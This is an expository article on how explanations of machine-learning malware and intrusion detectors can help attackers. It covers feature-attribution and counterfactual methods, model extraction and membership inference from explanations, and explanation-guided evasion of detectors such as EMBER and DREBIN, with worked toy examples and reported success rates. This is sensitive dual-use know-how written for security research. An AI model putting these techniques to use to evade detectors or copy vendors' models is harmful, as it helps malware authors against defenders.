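# Explanations as an attack surface for security classifiers

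## Detectors, explanations and attackers

Many security products use a machine-learning classifier, called a detector, to label files, network traffic, emails and web pages as malicious or benign. Engineers train the detector on large collections of known examples so that it can classify new ones. Earlier antivirus programs compared every file with a database of signatures, which are unique identifiers of known malware. Malware authors learned to vary their files until the signatures stopped matching. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) gives this as the reason the industry turned to machine learning.

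A trained detector can flag a file that nobody has seen before, but a large model's parameters don't show a person why it flagged the file. Researchers and vendors therefore add an explainer, a method that produces reasons for a verdict, often as a short list of the features that influenced it most. An analyst with a long queue of alerts can use the list to dismiss false alarms quickly, but a malware author can also use it to find out what to change. How much the malware author gains depends on what the explanation contains and how they obtained it.

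### From a file to a verdict

A detector first reduces each item to a fixed list of numbers, called features, and a trained model turns the list into a score. If the score is above some threshold, the verdict is "malicious". DREBIN, a detector for Android malware, uses a 0 or a 1 to record whether an app contains each of a set of permissions, web addresses and program components. Network detectors often use flow records. Each record describes one exchange between two machines, including its start time, duration, protocol, ports and number of packets and bytes. Some deep networks take in raw data and form their features internally, but they also produce a score and a verdict.

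An invented detector with five yes-or-no features of a Windows program is enough to show most of the arithmetic:

score = −1.4 + 2 (packed) + 1 (opens a socket at start) + 1.5 (writes to the startup folder) − 2.5 (validly signed) − 0.4 (has version information)

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a score above 0 means malicious. A packed program stores its code compressed or scrambled and unpacks it only when it runs. A socket is an endpoint for network communication. Windows runs everything in the startup folder each time the user logs in, so a program that writes there can run again after a restart. A valid digital signature ties the program to a publisher, and version information is text that names the product and its release. Both lower the score. A program with the first three features and neither of the last two scores −1.4 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.1, well above the threshold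 of 0.

### Attributions and counterfactuals

Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) survey explanation methods for security monitoring in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") and sort explanations into feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals. Attribution, the most popular type, gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the verdict towards malicious or benign.

The best-known attribution method is SHAP. Its inventors, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players. In SHAP the features are the players and the score is the payoff. Start from the average score over all inputs, which is the best guess about a file one knows nothing about. Reveal its features one at a time, and note how far the expected score moves when feature *i* comes out. That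 move can depend on which features came out earlier, so average it over every possible order. In symbols:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features, $f(S)$ is the expected score given only the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions at once. The most useful of the three is local accuracy, which requires the average score plus all the attributions to equal the score the model gave.

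For a model that simply adds up weighted features, as the toy detector does, the formula shrinks to weight × (value − average), provided the features are independent. Suppose each feature averages 0.5. The average score is then −0.6, and the file that scored 3.1 gets these attributions:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Opens a socket at start | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
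| Writes to the startup folder | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Validly signed | 0 | −2.5 | 1.25 |
| Has version information | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

They sum to 3.7, and −0.6 + 3.7 = 3.1. (The corollary that Lundberg and Lee print for linear models puts the intercept, −1.4 in this case, where the average score belongs. The sum then comes out at 2.3.)

The largest attribution in the table, 1.25, is for the file's lack of a valid signature. That value depends on the comparison group. If only one program in ten in the group had a valid signature, lacking one would be normal. The attribution would fall to 0.25 and packing would have the largest one, although the file, the detector and the score would be unchanged.

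Two other attribution methods are common in security research. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), runs the classifier on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the model's gradient for each feature along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's real and baseline values. The access each method requires probably matters more to an attacker than its formula. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only the model's outputs, while integrated gradients needs the model's gradients, which an outsider can rarely get except from a copy of the model.

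Explanation methods can disagree even on very simple functions. One example is min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole result to *x*₁, because *x*₂ is never the smaller number on the straight line from baseline to input, while Shapley values assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. On real security models, Bhusal and colleagues found that explainers differed widely in which features they marked relevant, so an attacker who follows one explainer's ranking may be acting on that explainer's quirks.

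A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have received a different verdict. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest that works, giving what they call the "closest possible world". They allow that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the single closest one, since people can change some things about themselves more easily than others. No single change brings the toy file's score below zero, as even a valid signature leaves it at 0.6. Four pairs of changes do, and one of them, adding a signature and removing the packing, brings the score to −1.4.

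Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one next time. They also note that operators worry people will use explanations to game their systems. Learning what to change is a fair aim for a software company whose installer an antivirus product has wrongly blocked, but a malware author with the same aim is trying to evade detection.

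### What attackers do and what they know

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), sorts attacks on predictive models, such as detectors, by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

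Evasion happens after training. The attacker alters a malicious input so that the detector classifies it as benign, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In research on images, the alteration usually has to be too small for a person to notice. The size of the change matters much less for malware, as long as the program still works as intended and does not look odd to an analyst.

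In a poisoning attack, the attacker gets tampered samples into the training data to make the detector less accurate overall or to make it misclassify a few chosen files. Poisoning can also create a backdoor. A backdoored detector behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, a pattern of feature values that the model has learned to associate with the attacker's chosen class. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the input at the time of use.

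Getting samples into a vendor's training data can be fairly easy. An attacker can submit files to threat intelligence platforms, which collect malware and pass it on. Antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels, so the attacker controls the file but not its label. In the taxonomy, this is called clean-label poisoning. Model extraction is classed separately, as a privacy attack in which the attacker infers a model's structure or parameters from its outputs, at best well enough to build a close copy.

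A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker can send inputs and see outputs but knows little else. Gray-box attackers fall in between. An important gray-box assumption in cybersecurity is that the attacker knows which features the detector uses, and an explanation that names features reveals part of this information. An attacker without access to the model can also train a surrogate, attack it with white-box tools and try the result on the real target. This is a standard method because adversarial examples transfer between models often enough.

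None of these attacks strictly needs an explanation, and real attackers may need only simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. An explanation helps an attacker only if it improves on techniques like these.

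### Changing a vector and changing a program

Much of the research is done in feature space, on the lists of numbers that a detector takes as input. Evading the toy detector there only requires setting "validly signed" to 1 and "packed" to 0. A real attacker works in problem space, on actual files and traffic, and must produce a program that runs. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out formally why this is harder.

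The first obstacle is that an attacker can compute features from a program but generally cannot compute a program from features. Many programs share the same feature vector, and some vectors correspond to no program. The mapping from programs to features also has no usable gradient, so an attacker cannot use the gradient of the classifier's score to work out changes to the file, as one can with the pixels of an image.

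The altered object must also meet four constraints. The attacker can use only certain transformations, and often only adds code because removing it might break something. The program has to keep its behaviour, which the attacker can only check by testing, since no general procedure decides whether two programs are equivalent. It should look plausible to a person who inspects it. It also has to survive preprocessing. If a product strips out unused code before it computes the features, adding code that never runs has no effect.

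These constraints make some of the toy detector's features harder to change than others. A valid signature requires a certificate that the operating system will accept. The malware may rely on the write to the startup folder to survive a restart, so removing it could defeat part of the program's purpose. Version information is easy to add but changes the score by only 0.4.

Code that an attacker adds to change one feature needs its own parameters and libraries, which alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. An attacker who starts at vector $x$ and aims for $x + \delta$ therefore lands at $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ represents the side effects. These side effects can raise or lower the score, and for software the attacker generally cannot predict them.

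Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. The reverse holds if the attacker can set every permitted feature to any permitted value, which is realistic for pixels but rarely for programs. An experiment on feature vectors alone can therefore rule out an attack but cannot establish that it would work on real files.

Such attacks are harder but still possible. In the same 2019 work, researchers automatically transplanted slices of code from benign Android apps into malicious ones, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The altered apps each took minutes to make and evaded both DREBIN and a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion. The attack assumed perfect knowledge of the detector. There is less evidence for network traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based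 Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that the attacker must modify actual packets, which has the same kind of side effects, and that researchers who had built problem-space attacks on such systems had not checked whether the altered traffic kept its malicious function.

### Who reads an explanation and who makes one

Several people may see the explanation for a detector's verdict. The vendor's staff use it to debug the detector, and a customer's analysts read it beside the alert. The person whose file the product blocked may get a shorter version. An attacker who poses as a customer gets the same explanation as a real one.

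In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and built a scheme with three stakeholders and four objectives. Model users work with a detector's output, model designers build and check the detector, and adversaries try to compromise it. The objectives are helping users decide, verifying the model, verifying the explanations, and using explanations offensively. Of the studies they classified, 58% aimed to help users decide. They observe that users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways but with opposite intent, and they criticise work that gives explanations to users and designers while also exposing those explanations to adversaries.

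Nadeem and colleagues' own tutorial illustrates how one explanation can be useful to both a designer and an attacker. They trained a detector on CTU-13, a public dataset of botnet and ordinary traffic, and ran SHAP on it. The detector relied heavily on the ports and on the start time of each flow. Start time is a clock reading, so every new flow will have a value quite unlike those in the training data. A designer who notices this knows to remove the feature, while an adversary learns that part of the verdict rests on something unrelated to malicious behaviour.

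The scheme sorts explanations by who uses them and for what, but not by how the adversary obtained them. A product shows or sends an exposed explanation to someone outside the vendor. The attacker produces an attacker-computed explanation, either on the target itself, through queries or full access, or on a surrogate.

| Reader | Stakeholder | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's staff | Designer | Internal, not exposed |
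| Customer's analyst | User | Exposed |
| Person whose file the product blocked | User | Exposed, often in brief |
| Attacker posing as a customer | Adversary | Exposed |
| Attacker with queries, full access or a surrogate | Adversary | Attacker-computed |

The vendor controls the first route. It can decide how many features to name, whether to print numbers and who receives them. Whatever it prints comes from the real detector, and the reader pays nothing beyond the customer price.

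On the second route, the attacker chooses the explainer and sees its full output, but has to generate the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues report that using LIME to explain one prediction of a large random forest, with 5,000 altered copies of the input, took under three seconds on a laptop. Against a remote product that accepts only files, the attacker would have to build and submit a real file for each copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries, for classifiers in general. If a similar figure holds for malware, an attacker limited to queries could often evade the detector with fewer queries than a LIME explanation would need. Explaining a surrogate model instead avoids submitting a file for each copy, but the explanations describe the surrogate and are useful only to the extent that it resembles the detector.

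One route can also lead to the other, since a reader with enough exposed attributions could recover the toy detector's weights and compute everything else themselves. Even so, each route needs its own evidence. Researchers who train a detector, run SHAP on it and build an attack from the output are studying an attacker who holds the model or a good copy. Removing explanations from a product would not hinder that attacker. An attacker who poses as a customer and reads three reasons in an alert has far less to work with. Measuring how much those reasons help would take a different experiment, in which the attacker sees only the alert.

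## What an explanation reveals beyond the verdict

The toy detector's verdict on the file in the last section is one word, "malicious". The SHAP attribution for the same file is five numbers, each of which depends on a weight inside the model. Someone who collects enough outputs like these can build a close copy of the detector, an attack called model extraction, and may also learn something about the vendor's training data.

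An exposed explanation, which the vendor computes and sends out, can give an attacker a lot of new information about the target. An attacker who runs SHAP or LIME through score queries only gets a summary of scores they already had, which may help them use those scores better but adds no new information.

### Rebuilding the toy detector

Suppose an attacker can submit programs to the toy detector and see the results. They submit the file as it is, then five versions of it that each differ in one feature:

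| Program submitted | Label | Score | Weight recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file unchanged | Malicious | 3.1 | |
| Without packing | Malicious | 1.1 | 2 |
| Without the socket | Malicious | 2.1 | 1 |
| Without the startup write | Malicious | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| With a valid signature | Malicious | 0.6 | −2.5 |
| With version information | Malicious | 2.7 | −0.4 |

Six scores are enough to recover the whole model. Each difference from 3.1 is a weight, and subtracting the three positive weights from 3.1 gives the constant, −1.4. For a linear detector with *d* features, the same method requires *d* + 1 scores.

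The attacker learns almost nothing from the six labels, which are all the same. With only five yes-or-no features, they could submit all 32 combinations and record the verdicts. The resulting table would be a perfect copy for practical purposes, although the weights would still be uncertain, since doubling every weight and the constant changes no verdict. An attacker who tried fewer combinations could easily miss the effect of version information, which changes the verdict only for an unsigned program that writes to the startup folder, is not packed and does not open a socket. Fifty such features would have about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to try.

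Labels are more useful when features can take any value. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Lowd and Meek's early work (2005) with framing the problem of reverse engineering a classifier through queries. For a linear detector, the attacker can take one malicious and one benign input and repeatedly halve the line between them to find the point where the verdict changes. From there, they move one feature a fixed distance and search for the change in a second feature that brings the input back to the boundary. This gives the ratio of the two features' weights, and the verdict depends only on these ratios. Ten labels narrow a search about a thousandfold, so the attacker needs roughly ten labels per feature, compared with one score per feature.

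An attacker can recover the weights far faster from attributions. For a linear detector, a feature's attribution equals weight × (value − average), so the attacker divides it by (value − average) to get the weight. If every average is 0.5, packing's weight is 1.0 / 0.5 = 2, and the missing signature's attribution gives the signature's weight as 1.25 / (−0.5) = −2.5. One explanation is enough to find all five weights, and the attacker can then calculate the constant from the file's score or the average score. An attacker who doesn't know the averages needs explanations for two programs that differ in every feature. Each weight is the feature's attribution when present minus its attribution when absent, which for packing is 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.

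The division requires exact numbers for every feature. If a product listed only its top three reasons in words, it would name the missing signature, the packing and the write to the startup folder. The reader would learn the direction and order of these three effects but not their sizes.

It is harder to say how much a counterfactual reveals. In the toy example, the counterfactual signs and unpacks the file. If the attacker knows that the explainer always makes the fewest possible changes, they can infer that no single change would flip the verdict. One reply then gives them seven labels: those of the original file, its five single-change neighbours and the benign version. These labels still don't determine the model's weights. With continuous features, however, the closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, and a single one can reveal the whole boundary of a linear model.

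For a linear detector, a label discloses the least, a score more, and a full attribution the most, while a counterfactual can disclose only as much as a few labels or nearly as much as a full attribution. This order does not hold for models in general. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations and found that no type of explanation was always the riskiest. The risk depended on whether the output preserved the quantity a particular attack needed, how the attacker obtained it, and what the attacker already knew.

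### Why the division fails for non-linear models

Suppose the vendor changes the toy detector so that packing counts only in unsigned programs. The file still scores 3.1, but SHAP now gives packing 0.75 and the missing signature 2.0, because it splits their joint effect between them. Dividing as before gives packing a weight of 1.5. This is wrong for every program, because packing adds 2 to the score of an unsigned program and 0 to that of a signed one. A linear copy built from these attributions gives an unsigned program that only opens a socket a score of 0.1, which means malicious, while the real detector gives it −0.4.

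Real detectors can contain many interactions like this. EMBER, a public dataset of features from Windows programs, was released with a gradient-boosted decision tree classifier, in which the effect of one feature often depends on the values of others. An attribution for such a model describes how it treats one file. To reconstruct the rest of the model's behavior, an attacker needs explanations of many files from the right parts of the feature space.

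### How many queries the theory allows

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out how many queries an attacker needs when the explainer returns gradients. For a linear model the gradient is simply the list of weights, so one query is enough. Their main theorem is about a neural network with one hidden layer of *h* units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i^\top x,\, 0)$$

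For each unit, a flat surface in the input space separates the inputs where the unit is on from those where it is off. These surfaces divide the space into regions, and within each region the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. Crossing the surface of unit *i* changes the gradient by $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$. The attacker therefore picks a random line, uses binary search to find two nearby points on it with different gradients, and subtracts one gradient from the other. After *h* searches, the attacker knows every unit's weights except the signs, which they get by solving 2*h* linear equations.

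With probability 1 − δ, this attack recovers an identical function in $O(h \log(h/\delta))$ queries, a bound that does not depend on the number of input features, *d*. An attacker who sees only scores can run the same attack by estimating each gradient from small changes to the input, but this multiplies the number of queries by about *d*. EMBER describes each program with 2,351 features, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), so for a network of this kind trained on EMBER, seeing the gradients could reduce the number of queries by a factor of more than a thousand.

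The theorem has demanding assumptions, though. The weight vectors $A_i$ must be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than features. The attacker also needs exact gradients and scores at any point they choose, but an attacker who has to submit real files can't query the many points that correspond to no program. The theorem doesn't apply to boosted trees either, because their score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

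Milli and colleagues also tested a simpler method that works for other networks, in which they trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its scores. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 score queries. For two larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Some explainers average the gradients over noisy versions of the input to produce cleaner pictures, but this made practically no difference to the attacker.

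*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) starts from the fact that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets the decision boundary at a right angle. This is because the closest counterfactual is the point where a ball growing around the input first touches the boundary. Each closest counterfactual therefore gives the attacker a flat approximation of the boundary around that point.

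If the model is linear, the approximation is exact and one query is enough, provided the product gives counterfactuals for both verdicts. Many products would give them only for the unfavourable verdict, as when a bank explains refusals but not approvals. The probability that at least one of *n* random queries returns a counterfactual is then $1-(1-v)^n$, where *v* is the share of the input space that gets the unfavourable verdict.

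Curved boundaries take longer. If the region of favourable verdicts is convex and smooth, the expected disagreement between copy and target shrinks as $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. With three features, doubling the queries halves the error. With 21 features, halving it takes about a thousand times as many queries, and with thousands of features the guarantee is worthless. (The error fell faster than this in their synthetic tests.) For networks built from the same on-off units as Milli and colleagues' but with any number of layers, they divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat inside each one. The probability of success is then at least

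$$1 - k(1 - v^*)^n$$

where *k* is the number of cells the boundary passes through and $v^*$ is the smallest share of the input space whose closest counterfactuals all fall in one of those cells. A more convoluted boundary means a larger *k* and a smaller $v^*$, and so more queries. Dissanayake and Dutta have no way to calculate either number for a real network, so the formula explains what makes a model hard to copy but cannot say how many queries a given detector would withstand.

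According to the 2026 review, Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly from counterfactuals, in many settings with far fewer queries than an earlier attack that used no explanations. But the explainer has to return the nearest counterfactual inside a box that the attacker specifies, and Magara and colleagues point out that deployed products rarely offer this.

### What happened when researchers tried it

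Extraction experiments usually report fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target agree. The first study to use counterfactuals, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020), trained the copy on each queried input and its counterfactual. Dissanayake and Dutta noticed that this misplaces the copy's boundary, because training treats counterfactuals as ordinary examples and keeps the boundary away from them. They changed the training to keep the boundary close to the counterfactuals, and used counterfactuals only for unfavourable verdicts.

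*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses LIME and SHAP explanations to choose queries. The attack takes an input, changes the three features that the explanation ranks highest to make new inputs, gets their labels from the model and repeats. It then trains a copy of the model on everything it has collected.

| Attack | Target's data | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aïvodji and colleagues, counterfactuals | Census income | 1,000 | 94% |
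| | Criminal reoffending | 1,000 | 93% |
| | Credit card default | 1,000 | 98% |
| Dissanayake and Dutta, counterfactuals | Census income | 400 | 94% |
| | Criminal reoffending | 400 | 96% |
| | Credit card default | 400 | 99% |
| AUTOLYCUS, SHAP | Census income, logistic regression | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| | Census income, decision tree | 1,000 | 93.7% |
| | Breast cancer, logistic regression | 100 | 99.2% |

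These figures are high for so few queries, but they don't show how much the explanations contributed. Measuring that requires running the same attack with and without the explanation, while keeping the number of queries and the attacker's other knowledge fixed. The 2026 review found that many studies change several things at once.

Aïvodji and colleagues compared their copies with one trained on labels alone. On the census data, the label-only copy reached 81% fidelity with 8,059 labelled inputs, while counterfactuals gave 94% with 1,000 queries. But the label-only copy was only 76% accurate on the task itself, compared with 85% for the target. A model with that much data should probably do better, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of counterfactuals. When the attacker had to make up inputs without knowing what real ones looked like, fidelity on the census data fell to around 85%.

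The case that attributions help attackers extract models has weakened more. The scoping review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that explanations let attackers extract models with fewer queries than predictions alone. Magara and colleagues then ran AUTOLYCUS on six datasets and five types of model, and in each of the 30 combinations compared using the features that SHAP ranked highest with using features picked at random. SHAP's ranking made no difference on average (−0.16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35), and LIME's did no better.

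LIME sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins, and its explanations give the attacker the edges of the input's bin as well as a ranking. Placing new queries next to those edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on one dataset. But by default the edges are quartiles of the data that the explainer uses for comparison, so they don't depend on the model. An attacker who computed quartiles from their own data did equally well. The service's edges had a clear advantage, of 5.4 points, only when the attacker's data covered few of the classes.

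Magara and colleagues later built an attack that works without explanations, and it beat AUTOLYCUS by 3.8 points on average. It did worse on purely categorical data. It also assumes that the target returns probabilities and that the attacker knows the target's model type.

These results are good evidence that a SHAP ranking is a poor guide to where to query next. They don't show that SHAP values are safe to publish, because AUTOLYCUS uses the values only to rank features. On a linear model, an attacker can recover the weights from the values by division, as the toy detector shows, and would need fewer than a thousand queries. Magara and colleagues say they did not test other uses of the values.

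Most of these experiments used census, credit, court or medical records, or images. The 2026 review, whose search ran to August, marks only one of its 13 extraction studies as using security data. In that study, Kuppa and Le-Khac attacked boosted trees and neural networks, and counterfactuals gave better copies than predictions alone. Neither the review nor *CUTPURSE* includes a study from 2025 or 2026 that extracts a malware or intrusion detector through its explanations. Malware data would be a harder test in at least one respect, because the attacker would have to submit real files, while the experiments on tabular data accepted any row of numbers within the permitted ranges.

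### Learning about the data instead of the model

*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, treats membership inference as a separate attack from extraction. The attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. For a spam filter, the record might be a private email. For a malware detector, it might be a sample whose author wants to know if the vendor has already collected it.

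The 2026 review summarises the founding study by Shokri and colleagues (2021). They found that the variance of a gradient explanation across features depends on where the record lies relative to the decision boundary, and that training records tend to lie in different places from new ones. A simple threshold on that variance could therefore distinguish training records from new ones to some extent. A classifier trained on the whole explanation did slightly better. How much the explanations leaked about the training data depended on the number of features and classes and on how far the model had overfitted. Integrated gradients generally leaked less than raw gradients.

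Later results have been mixed. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the distance between a record and its counterfactual to identify training records. On one credit dataset, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of outside records, they correctly identified 5.1% of training records, about five times the rate expected from guessing. On several census and diabetes set-ups, however, the attack was close to chance. Liu and colleagues used explanations to decide which parts of an image to disturb, then measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. In a representative test, they identified 2.2 to 3.7% of training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. A version of their attack without explanations also improved a lot on older methods, so explanations account for only part of the improvement. Kuppa and Le-Khac tested membership inference on security data, but before researchers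 began reporting results at such low false-positive rates.

An explanation can also reveal the input it describes, even if that input was never in the training set. Anyone who knows the toy detector's weights and averages can calculate the input from its attributions. An attribution of 1.0 for packing means the program was packed, and −1.0 means it was not. Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values allow perfect reconstruction of the input to a linear regression. A customer who shares an alert with full attributions may therefore also be sharing a description of the file.

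### What a stolen copy is worth

A copy of the classifier lets the attacker test any number of changes offline, where the vendor can't see them. But malware authors can get a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real classifier, without stealing anything. The original release of the EMBER dataset covers 1.1 million files and comes with a trained classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes EMBER as still widely used in academic work. *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (2021) simulates this situation by training the victim on about 600,000 EMBER samples and the attacker's surrogate on 199,800 others.

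A surrogate trained on public data should learn what malware generally looks like, but not the target's particular mistakes or the vendor's threshold. Suppose an attacker's surrogate has all the toy detector's weights right but a constant of −1.9 instead of −1.4. After the attacker adds a signature and version information to the toy file, the surrogate scores it at −0.3, so the change seems to work. The real detector scores the altered file at 0.2 and blocks it. A few queries to the real detector would be enough to correct the constant, which suggests that the easiest attack is often to adjust a public surrogate with a little information from the target. Exposed scores can supply that information too, as they did when outsiders copied Proofpoint's email filter.

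High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a copy is useful for evasion. Researchers usually measure fidelity on ordinary inputs, while attackers are interested in unusual ones near the decision boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta's copy of the census model agreed with the target on 94% of real records but on 91% of inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. The experiments in the table measured only fidelity, not whether malware altered to fool a stolen copy gets past the target more often than malware altered to fool a surrogate trained on public data.

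## Evading detectors by following feature attributions

An attacker who has a detector, a stolen copy or a surrogate can run an explainer on their own malware and use the attributions to decide what to change. Researchers have tried this against malware and network detectors and have often reported evasion rates above 90%. These rates are hard to interpret because few of the experiments show how well the same attacker would have done without an explanation, and several of the detectors had probably learned quirks of a test network that almost any attack could exploit.

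### From a ranking to an altered file

*Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure that most later attacks follow in some form. The attacker trains a surrogate model and picks a malicious file that the target detects. An explainer ranks the file's features by their effect on the surrogate's score. The attacker discards the features that would be hard to change without breaking the program, then changes the rest in order of rank until the target classifies the file as benign.

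The toy detector's file scored 3.1, and its features rank in this order: missing signature, packing, startup write, socket, missing version information. Suppose the attacker has no certificate and needs the startup write, so the missing signature and the startup write can't change. Removing the packing lowers the score to 1.1, then delaying the socket lowers it to 0.1, and adding version information lowers it to −0.3, which is benign.

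The ranking made no difference here. No two of the three permitted changes bring the score below zero, so the attacker needs all three and could make them in any order. The attacker did benefit from knowing which features the detector uses and which of them could change. A ranking should matter more when there are many permitted features and only a few have much effect. The version of EMBER that Rosenberg and colleagues used has 2,381 features per program. They argue for changing as few as possible because features depend on one another, so each change can take manual work, and because each change can make an anomaly detector more likely to flag the file.

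An attacker also can't tell from a ranking what value to give a feature. This is a problem for numerical features, which may have thousands of alternatives rather than the single one a yes-or-no feature has. Rosenberg and colleagues handled this by trying a fixed list of safe values for each feature and keeping the value that gave the lowest score.

### How this differs from following the gradient

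A plain gradient attack uses the slope of the model's error. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every feature by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\bigr)$$

Here *L* is the model's loss and *y* is the true label, "malicious". This works well on pixels, but on a network flow it can produce impossible records, such as one whose average packet is longer than its longest packet. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much of the attack's success depends on such records. With ε at 0.1, FGSM succeeded 63.7% of the time, and 51.5% after they repaired the impossible records. The rate for projected gradient descent, an iterated version of FGSM, fell from 74.6% to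 58.8%, so each attack lost about a fifth of its success. The repair enforced rules only on the features, so having to rebuild real traffic could lower these rates further.

An attack that changes only one or two features risks breaking fewer rules, but a gradient attack can also be selective. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes the Jacobian saliency map attack, which uses derivatives to find the few features that most affect the output and changes only those. An attack guided by explanations therefore differs from a gradient attack in how the attacker ranks the features. This difference is small when the explainer is integrated gradients, which averages the same derivatives along a path.

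The two rankings can still disagree, even for the toy detector. Its gradient is its list of weights, so the signature, at −2.5, ranks first. But if signatures are rare in the comparison group, the missing signature's attribution can drop to fourth place, although adding a signature would still lower the score by 2.5. Attributions measure how each feature moved this file's score away from the average, while an attacker wants to know which change would move the score furthest from its current value. An attribution can badly understate the effect of changing a feature whose current value is typical of the comparison group.

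Attributions have advantages over gradients in other settings. Boosted trees have no useful gradient, so a gradient attack needs a neural surrogate, while SHAP runs on the trees directly. A gradient also describes the effect of very small changes, but changes to a file are often large. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the difficulty of changing a feature is hard to put into a formula, so they prefer to let a person choose from a ranked list. Amich and Eshete's EG-Booster (2021) uses explanations to drop useless changes from an ordinary gradient attack and add better ones, though they tested it on images.

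A fair test of what an attribution adds would therefore compare an attack guided by it with a gradient or search attack that is allowed to change the same features. Comparing against random feature choice is easier, but random choice is a weak baseline.

### Early attacks on malware detectors

Demetrio and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They found that it relied heavily on the file header, and they evaded it by changing a small number of header bytes. Rosenberg and colleagues, at the security company Deep Instinct, then attacked EMBER's boosted tree classifier, a detector that uses many kinds of features, with a small neural network as their surrogate. They altered actual Windows programs, changing only properties that do not affect how a program runs, and tried to disguise all 97,570 malicious test files that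 the classifier had detected.

They repeated the attack with four explainers, including SHAP and integrated gradients, and with a random order of features:

| What the attacker's surrogate shares with the target | Evasion, four explainers | Evasion, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and features | 37.7% | 36.4% |
| Features only | 34.4–35.1% | 11.5% |
| About a third of all features, no training data | 34.0–34.4% | 0.1% |

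An attacker who knew little about the target classifier still evaded it with a third of the files, changing fewer than four features on average. An earlier attack by other researchers, which learned by trial and error which operations to apply to a file, evaded the same classifier with less than 25% of files.

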